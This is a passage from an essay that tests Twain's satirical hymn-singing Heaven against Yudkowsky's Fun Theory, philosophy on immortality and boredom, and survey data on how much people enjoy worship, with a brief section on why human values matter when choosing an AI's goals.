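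Twain's agreement with Yudkowsky may count for less because Twain was writing a story, and a Heaven with work, pain and weeping mothers gave him more to write about than a perfectly contented one, whatever he thought about the afterlife. In the comments on Yudkowsky's Laws, a reader called komponisto pointed out that people love stories about lives they would hate to lead, and questioned whether Fun Theory should be tied so closely to storytelling.

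Heaven's government conflicts with the Laws more than anything else there. Under the thirteenth, people shouldn't be the pawns of more powerful gods, and under the fourteenth, they shouldn't have to compete with vastly superior beings. Yudkowsky's examples are Aslan, the divine lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, and the superintelligent machines in Iain Banks's Culture novels, which leave the human characters with little that matters to do. He suggests keeping the gods well away from everyone else. Twain's patriarchs do keep away, mostly to avoid being hugged. But Heaven also ranks its poets and soldiers in a single order that includes everybody who has ever died, so the shoemaker who has finally begun to write will find Shakespeare and Billings far ahead of him. In the fifteenth Law, Yudkowsky objects to this sort of contest, in which very few people can be the best at anything. Sandy also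 has no control over Heaven's politics, and in the sixteenth Law Yudkowsky regrets that modern citizens have so little control over theirs.

Twain is more relaxed about choice than Yudkowsky. People in his Heaven can have almost anything they ask for, and they usually lose no more than an afternoon by it. Yudkowsky warns in his seventeenth Law that extra options can make people unhappy, because they dwell on what they gave up, and that it isn't enough to reply that "people can always just say no". Stormfield avoids this because he can undo his choices. He can drop the harp and pick it up again, and Sandy can go back to being seventy-two. The unhappiest case in the story is the bereaved mother, who can't get her baby back.

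Stormfield's Heaven does well on the twenty-seventh Law, which says that a better world should shock its author and make him feel out of place. Stormfield learns how little California, his planet and even Shakespeare count for there. Twain didn't make this Heaven to flatter people like Stormfield, whereas Satan thinks someone made the other Heaven to flatter God.

Philosophers of religion would call it a "dynamic" heaven, where people keep developing, rather than a "static" one, where they don't. *In Defence of Inactivity* notes that dynamic heavens are popular now, partly because they seem to solve the problem of eternal boredom, but argues that static ones solve it better. Twain and Yudkowsky both assume that people need something to do.

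### Hope, evil and AI

Yudkowsky claims three uses for all this. The first is to give people hope. He argues that if every imagined future looks like a bad place to live, fewer people will work to bring about a good one. He has in mind critics of longer lifespans, such as the bioethicist Leon Kass, who say that people who lived much longer would only be bored. Twain's joke about Heaven supports these critics, so Yudkowsky has to show that the choir is tedious because of what people do there, not because it goes on forever. The best answer would be a convincing description of a long and interesting life. "Stormfield" is a start, though Twain covers only a few decades of Stormfield's eternity.

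The second use is an answer to theodicy, the attempt to explain why a good God permits evil. Believers sometimes say that a world without hardship would leave no room for courage or self-reliance. Yudkowsky's Laws keep hardship but are meant to arrange it better. A man who loses both legs because someone else drove badly has not obviously gained in self-reliance, and a kinder designer could have given him challenges he was able to meet. The argument only requires describing a world that is clearly better than ours, not the best possible one. *Fun Theory*, LessWrong's page on the subject, calls it "the fully general reply to religious theodicy", which goes too far. The argument works against the claim that suffering builds character, but not against a believer who says that God permits evil for reasons no human could understand.

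The third use concerns AI. Working out what makes a life worth living shows how many things people care about, including challenge, novelty, friendship and the freedom to plan their own future. Yudkowsky argues that these are facts about human beings, and that a mind built in some other way needn't share any of them, or even get bored. People tire of a game they have played a thousand times, but a machine that maximised some quantity would find the best available action and repeat it for ever. He expects that a powerful AI whose goals nobody had chosen carefully would fill the galaxy with something worthless by human standards, so he wants people to choose an AI's goals precisely.

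One reader objected that advanced creatures that had evolved would probably value novelty and challenge too. That may be true, but it offers only limited comfort about AI systems, because engineers design and train them. Today's language models raise a newer difficulty for the argument. They are trained on enormous amounts of human writing and can produce very good explanations of why an endless choir would be dull, though this doesn't establish whether a system would act on such an explanation.

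The hymn-singing Heaven supports only a small part of this argument. Yudkowsky fears a future shaped by a mind that doesn't share human values, but the believers who invented Heaven did have human values. Their example supports the point that people can leave out most of what they enjoy even when describing their own paradise. Someone listing goals for an AI could presumably do the same.

One response is to stop describing paradise in detail. Carlsmith has elsewhere distinguished "concrete" utopias, in which the good life is recognisable, from "sublime" ones, in which the emphasis is on how far the best future might exceed anything people can now picture. He doesn't share Orwell's distaste for the concrete kind. He thinks Omelas, the happy city in Ursula Le Guin's story that depends on the misery of one child, sounds not so bad without the child. He also thinks that people's failure to describe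 a perfect society is weak evidence about how good the future could be. A sublime utopia avoids Twain's mockery because it has no details to ridicule. But it resembles the Heaven of Orwell's preachers, who promise "bliss" without describing it, so nobody can check whether they would enjoy it.

Concrete utopias can also fail without their inhabitants noticing. In "No Easy Eutopia" (2025), the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that a rich, free and happy civilisation could still miss most of the good it might have achieved, through a single moral mistake such as mistreating digital minds. On one model they consider, the value of a future is the product of many separate factors, so a low score on any one of them lowers the total. A civilisation that scored 80 per cent on each of ten factors would reach only about 11 per cent of the best possible value. Stormfield discovered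 what was wrong with the choir in less than a day, but the citizens of such a civilisation might be happy and never discover their mistake.

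## Would nobody enjoy it?

People who laugh at Twain's choir may be agreeing with any of three claims: that people don't enjoy worship and singing, that they would stop enjoying them if the singing never ended, or that no mind of any kind could enjoy them for ever. A woman whose favourite hour of the week is the Sunday service shows that some people enjoy worship, but not that anyone would enjoy it for eternity, because her service ends.

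### How people rate church

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Alan Krueger helped develop the Day Reconstruction Method, a survey in which people divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt in each one. Kahneman complained in The Daily Princetonian's *Kahneman, Krueger develop happiness survey* (2005) that earlier surveys asked only "superficial, general questions". Yudkowsky thinks believers feel obliged to say they enjoy worship, so the method suits the subject well. A believer may find it easier to admit that last night's service dragged than that worship bores her.

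Kahneman, Krueger and their colleagues tried the method on 909 employed women in Texas in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004). The study treated prayer, worship and meditation as one activity, during which the women's positive feelings averaged 4.35 on a scale from 0 to 6. This ranked fourth of sixteen activities, just behind relaxing (4.42) and almost level with eating (4.34). Television scored 4.19, work 3.62 and commuting, the lowest, 3.45. Sex came first at 5.10, so Satan is right to rank it first, but not to value it above all other pleasures combined. He is also wrong about how enjoyable worship is, at least for these women.

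The American Time Use Survey, a much larger government study, has sometimes asked people to rate their activities in a similar way. *Religion, Time Use, and Affective Well-Being* (Lim, 2016) uses the answers of 8,817 people who described a Sunday between 2010 and 2013. Lim counted an activity as pleasant if happiness during it was stronger than any tiredness, stress, sadness or pain. Worship came eleventh of 73 activities, close to hobbies. Churchgoers spent 131 minutes more on religious activities that day than other people, well past the hour and a quarter that Satan gives as the limit. They also enjoyed the journey to church, although Satan says that people don't look forward to going.

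Other analyses rank worship higher still. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The happiest, least stressful, most meaningful jobs in America* (2023), a Washington Post analysis of four rounds of the survey between 2010 and 2021, puts religious and spiritual activities first for both happiness and meaning, with sport and exercise second for happiness. For 2021 alone, FlowingData's *Where We Find Meaning in the Everyday* ranks religious practices second for meaning, behind looking after other people's children, and relaxing and leisure last.

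But these ratings come from people who chose to worship. Only about 22 per cent of Lim's Sunday sample went to a service, and the rest might have been as bored there as Satan expects. Some of the congregations Twain sat in probably included more people who had come out of duty. Lim's churchgoers also spent about 74 per cent of their Sunday in a mainly positive mood, against 65 per cent for everyone else, and a substantial gap remained when Lim left out religious activities. So part of worship's high score may reflect the kind of people who go.

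This selection matters less for Heaven than it would for a compulsory church on earth, because the people who hope to go to Heaven are mostly believers. Twain's first premise, that most people get little pleasure from worship, may still be true of the general public, but it is probably false of the people who would fill the choir. However, these surveys did not measure whether people still enjoy a service after twelve hours.

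### Composing new hymns

In the comments on Yudkowsky's Laws, a reader called komponisto wrote that endless hymns might be fine for someone who enjoys music, and suggested, "suppose you got to compose your own hymns." This would answer several of Satan's complaints, since a composer has variety, something to think about and a skill to improve. Another reader agreed that music is a large source of fun but thought it must be finite.

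The supply of possible tunes is finite but very large. A verse in common metre, the pattern of "Amazing Grace", has 28 syllables. With one note to each syllable and eight notes to choose from, there are 8²⁸, or about 2 × 10²⁵, possible tunes. A choir that sang one a minute without stopping would need about 4 × 10¹⁹ years to sing them all, which is nearly three billion times the age of the universe. Most of those tunes would be ugly or hard to tell apart, so the supply of good ones is much smaller. Still, a composer has far more to do than Twain's singers. Komponisto's suggestion abandons the Heaven Twain mocked and defends a different musical one.

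### Too much of a good thing

Psychologists have studied satiation, the loss of pleasure in something with repetition, mostly using food and music. Joseph Redden (2008) had people eat 22 jelly beans one at a time. Some saw each bean's flavour on a screen, while others saw only that it was another jelly bean. Those who saw the flavours tired more slowly, although everyone ate the same kinds. How fast people tire therefore depends partly on what they notice, and a singer who listened for small differences between performances might take longer to tire than Stormfield did.

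Twain specifies that the singing in Heaven is "not relieved by intervals of quiet". Experiments by Leif Nelson and Tom Meyvis (2008) suggest that this would make it worse for anyone who liked it. People enjoyed a song or a massage more when it was interrupted, because they had less chance to get used to it. Yet they preferred not to be interrupted, and perhaps this is why someone inventing a Heaven would leave out the breaks. Breaks also made unpleasant noises more irritating, so they would help only the choir members who liked hymns.

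People can also overestimate how bored they will be. Ed O'Brien (2019) found that people who repeated an experience, such as visiting a museum exhibit or watching a film, enjoyed the repeat more than people predicted, and noticed things they had missed the first time. A reader who imagines the choir and feels bored within seconds may be making the same error, although a hymn of a dozen words offers less to discover on a repeat than a film does.

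These experiments lasted from minutes to days, but monks can sing the same words for decades. The Rule of Saint Benedict, from the sixth century, has them gather for eight services a day and sing all 150 psalms every week, so a monk who follows it for fifty years sings the whole set about 2,600 times. Many have stayed and said they were happy. But boredom was a familiar enough danger in monasteries to have its own name, acedia, and the fourth-century monk Evagrius wrote that it makes the sun seem to stop in the sky. Monks also choose the life, can usually leave it, and spend much of the day on other work. Their experience shows that some people can sing the same words for a lifetime, with breaks for other work.

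### The singer who was 342

The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that any endless life would go wrong, whatever it contained. He took his example from a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos drank an elixir her father made and has been 42 for three hundred years. She is a famous singer, but she is bored, cold and indifferent to everyone. She says that in the end singing and silence are the same. She refuses to drink the elixir again, and dies.

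Williams thinks people have reason to go on living because of desires he calls "categorical". Most desires are conditional on being alive, so a man wants dinner if he will be alive to eat it. But he may also want to finish a book or see his daughter grow up, and this gives him a reason to stay alive. A person with a settled character has a limited range of such desires. Williams argues that, given enough time, she will satisfy them or tire of them, as Elina did.

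She could avoid boredom if her character and interests changed completely every few centuries, since she would always have something new to want. But then she has to ask why she should look forward to the later stages, which would belong to someone who cares about none of the things she cares about now. Williams requires both that the person who lives on is really her and that the life she gets makes sense as something she hopes for.

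In "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994), the American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied that Williams had overlooked repeatable pleasures, which are common. Some pleasures leave no reason to repeat them, such as climbing a mountain to prove that one can overcome a fear of heights. Fischer's examples of repeatable ones include sex, good food, great music and, for some people, prayer. Nobody wants these all the time, but he sees no reason why they should ever stop being enjoyable if they are spaced out among other activities. He also thinks people can change a great deal and remain themselves, as they do in an ordinary life, if the changes happen gradually and for reasons they accept.

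Fischer's argument requires people to recover completely between one occasion and the next. If a weekly pleasure came back each time at 99.9 per cent of its previous strength, 37 per cent of it would be left after a thousand weeks, or about nineteen years, and almost nothing after two centuries. In an experiment lasting a few weeks, such slow decay would look the same as full recovery. Fischer has better evidence from everyday life. A woman of seventy has eaten about 25,000 breakfasts, and if each had been 0.1 per cent less enjoyable than the last, she would have stopped enjoying them by the age of thirty. Instead, the pleasure returns each morning with her hunger.

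A desire to worship probably returns in the same way for some people but not for others. For those in whom it does, Fischer's argument supports a Heaven with hymns, but not twelve hours of them a day, because the desire, like hunger, needs time to return after it is satisfied.

*In Defence of Inactivity*, by Jonathan Hill, describes how other philosophers have looked for desires that last. Donald Bruckner points out that new kinds of activity may appear over an infinite time. J. Jeremy Wisnewski imagines someone who has mastered every musical instrument and wants to go on living because somebody invents another. Mikel Burley objects that a desire that an invention could revive so easily was never deep enough to live for. That seems too harsh, because a musician can care deeply about music and still need something new to play.

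### Minds that don't tire

Twain's Satan gives a counterexample to the claim that every mind would eventually get bored. He tells Michael and Gabriel that he pities human beings because they can have sex only briefly and not very often, whereas immortals like themselves continue it "unbroken and without withdrawal for centuries". The God of the hymn-singing Heaven doesn't get bored either, since he listens to the same dozen words every day and purrs. In "Letters from the Earth", boredom depends on the kind of creature, so Satan shows at most that the hymns don't suit human beings as they are.

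Hill argues that even a human being could enjoy an eternity with nothing to do. He thinks Williams and most of his critics share an assumption he calls Boredom By Default, that people slide into boredom unless something keeps them interested. So they ask what the saved could do to hold it off. Williams shows that having a categorical desire is enough to make a person want to live, but Hill says he then assumes that a person without one would want to die, which doesn't follow.

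Hill concludes that people get bored when their situation doesn't match their deeper desires and they see no way to bring the two closer. A protester also lives in a world that doesn't match her desires, but she can act to change it, so she isn't bored. It follows that someone whose situation did match her desires wouldn't get bored, even if nothing happened.

She could still have desires. Hill distinguishes wanting to achieve something from wanting to keep it. The desire to win the lottery ends when a person wins, but the desire to remain a millionaire continues and is satisfied for as long as the money lasts. He calls the second kind a "stability desire" and says that a person with only stability desires would be perfectly serene. She could never be bored as long as nothing relevant changed.

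This is a good reply to Williams, but it shows less than Hill wants. Hill defines boredom as a mismatch between desires and circumstances, so a serene person is by definition not bored. But the people eating jelly beans came to enjoy them less, and this didn't require wanting anything else. A serene singer might keep wanting to sing but enjoy it less and less. To show that she would be happy, Hill has to assume that getting what she wants keeps feeling good.

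He also considers a man whose only desire is to stare at a wall. With a wall to stare at, he would never be bored, but nobody would envy him. Hill answers that the saved want God, and have spent their lives learning to want God more and other things less. He draws on Orthodox Christian writers such as Gregory of Sinai, for whom hard spiritual work eventually leads to stillness. This also helps with Williams's worry about becoming someone else, because serenity would complete a change the believer began on purpose, though Hill's answer fits a monk much better than Satan's churchgoers.

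Hill is equally doubtful about dynamic Heavens, whose defenders say there is always more of God to know. He answers that painting a wall doesn't become more worthwhile if the wall is infinitely large. He adds that if activity eventually bores people, it should exhaust them too, yet philosophers readily suppose that God will cure tiredness but seldom boredom. Hill suspects this is because successful academics are bad at resting.

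Hill's Heaven is silent, however, and his account of it doesn't make the choir any better. It shows only that a mind could want nothing except to stay in the choir, and most people would have to be changed a great deal to have such a mind.

### Changing the singers

In his twenty-third Law, Yudkowsky advises anyone designing a good world to consider changing people's surroundings before changing their minds, and to prefer small mental changes to large ones. He thinks altering minds is far harder to do well and raises worse ethical problems, and that a designer who tries it will soon be unable to imagine the result. This is sensible advice for the choir, because it would be simpler to shorten the service, or to let people leave as Stormfield does, than to change millions of people so that they enjoy a bad hymn.

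Some of Yudkowsky's readers disagreed. Dagon thought that many people would happily live in a world that broke the Laws if they could change themselves to enjoy it more, and found this Law strange because improving minds was much of what advanced technology was for. masha wondered whether Yudkowsky preferred to improve surroundings because of a moralistic belief that pleasure ought to be "meaningful". Elsewhere on LessWrong, a commenter planned to have a friendly AI remove boredom from their own brain, and thought this more sensible than rearranging the universe to suit a monkey's brain. The same person later wrote that they were deeply distressed by the prospect of a future in which humans were no longer useful, and another reader quoted the earlier plan and asked what had changed. People may find it easier to agree to lose boredom in general than to stop minding the loss of a particular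 thing.

The commenter grendelkhan took the idea to an extreme in a story where the saved and the damned go into the same fiery pit, but the saved have had their brains altered to enjoy it. If a designer only has to make people happy with where they are, it doesn't matter whether the place is Heaven or Hell. The story is a reason to doubt that people want only happiness from Heaven. Someone who thinks they do can reply that the pit seems horrible only because readers imagine being in it with their present minds.

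Boredom is also useful. A reader commenting on Alicorn's *Local Ordinances of Fun* (2012) argued that boredom, like pain, is unpleasant but prompts people to look for something better, and that anyone who couldn't feel it would make worse decisions. Williams made the related point that a person may escape boredom by failing to notice or think about enough. A singer in the choir who couldn't be bored would have lost the feeling that sent Stormfield off to find a better Heaven, and might never ask for it back.

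Alicorn doesn't want anyone to tamper with her mind against her will, but she doesn't want to live under Yudkowsky's Laws either. She hates surprises, for example, and the ninth Law recommends pleasant ones. She also asks why life should have to keep getting better if it is already wonderful, which is close to Hill's idea of a stability desire. More generally, she objects that people differ too much for one set of rules to suit them all. If she is right, neither a compulsory choir nor a compulsory programme of novelty would suit everyone, and a few people might choose the choir without having their minds altered.

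Suppose, though, that everyone could safely choose never to be bored. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from living a boring life. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, Bostrom thinks technology could easily deal with the feeling, by making people blissful or filling ordinary things with a sense of meaning. The harder question is whether their lives would then be objectively boring, which would make their delight a kind of mistake. An altered singer might be fascinated by the ten-thousandth repetition of the hymn, even though the hymn hadn't changed.

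Bostrom doesn't think a life has to keep growing to avoid this. He compares a life without further progress to a kaleidoscope, which follows fixed rules within fixed limits but keeps producing new patterns. Such a life is open to Komponisto's composer but not to Twain's singers. Bostrom also ends up recommending something close to worship. When machines can do everything else better, religious ritual may be among the few things people still have to do for themselves, because they can't send a robot to church in their place. Alexander doubts this because going to church might mean no more to people than doing their taxes if they knew for certain which religion was true. The same could apply to worship in Heaven, since the saved presumably do know.

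Anyone who would change people so that they never got bored has to assume that a life is good for a person if it feels good to her, or at least that her verdict after the change should count. John Rawls came close to this view in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure was counting blades of grass, and accepted that this was good for him. Someone who rejects the change has to assume that what a life contains matters as well as how it feels, or that people's present wishes should carry some weight in deciding who they become. Hill can avoid part of the dispute by claiming that God is worth an eternity of attention, but that will persuade only people who already believe it.

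Trying the choir for a day, as Stormfield did, won't settle this. He could judge it because his tastes didn't change while he was there. A man made unable to feel bored for a day would probably recommend the choir while he was in it, and might be appalled once the change was reversed. Neither opinion would be neutral, because the change would affect the tastes he was judging by.
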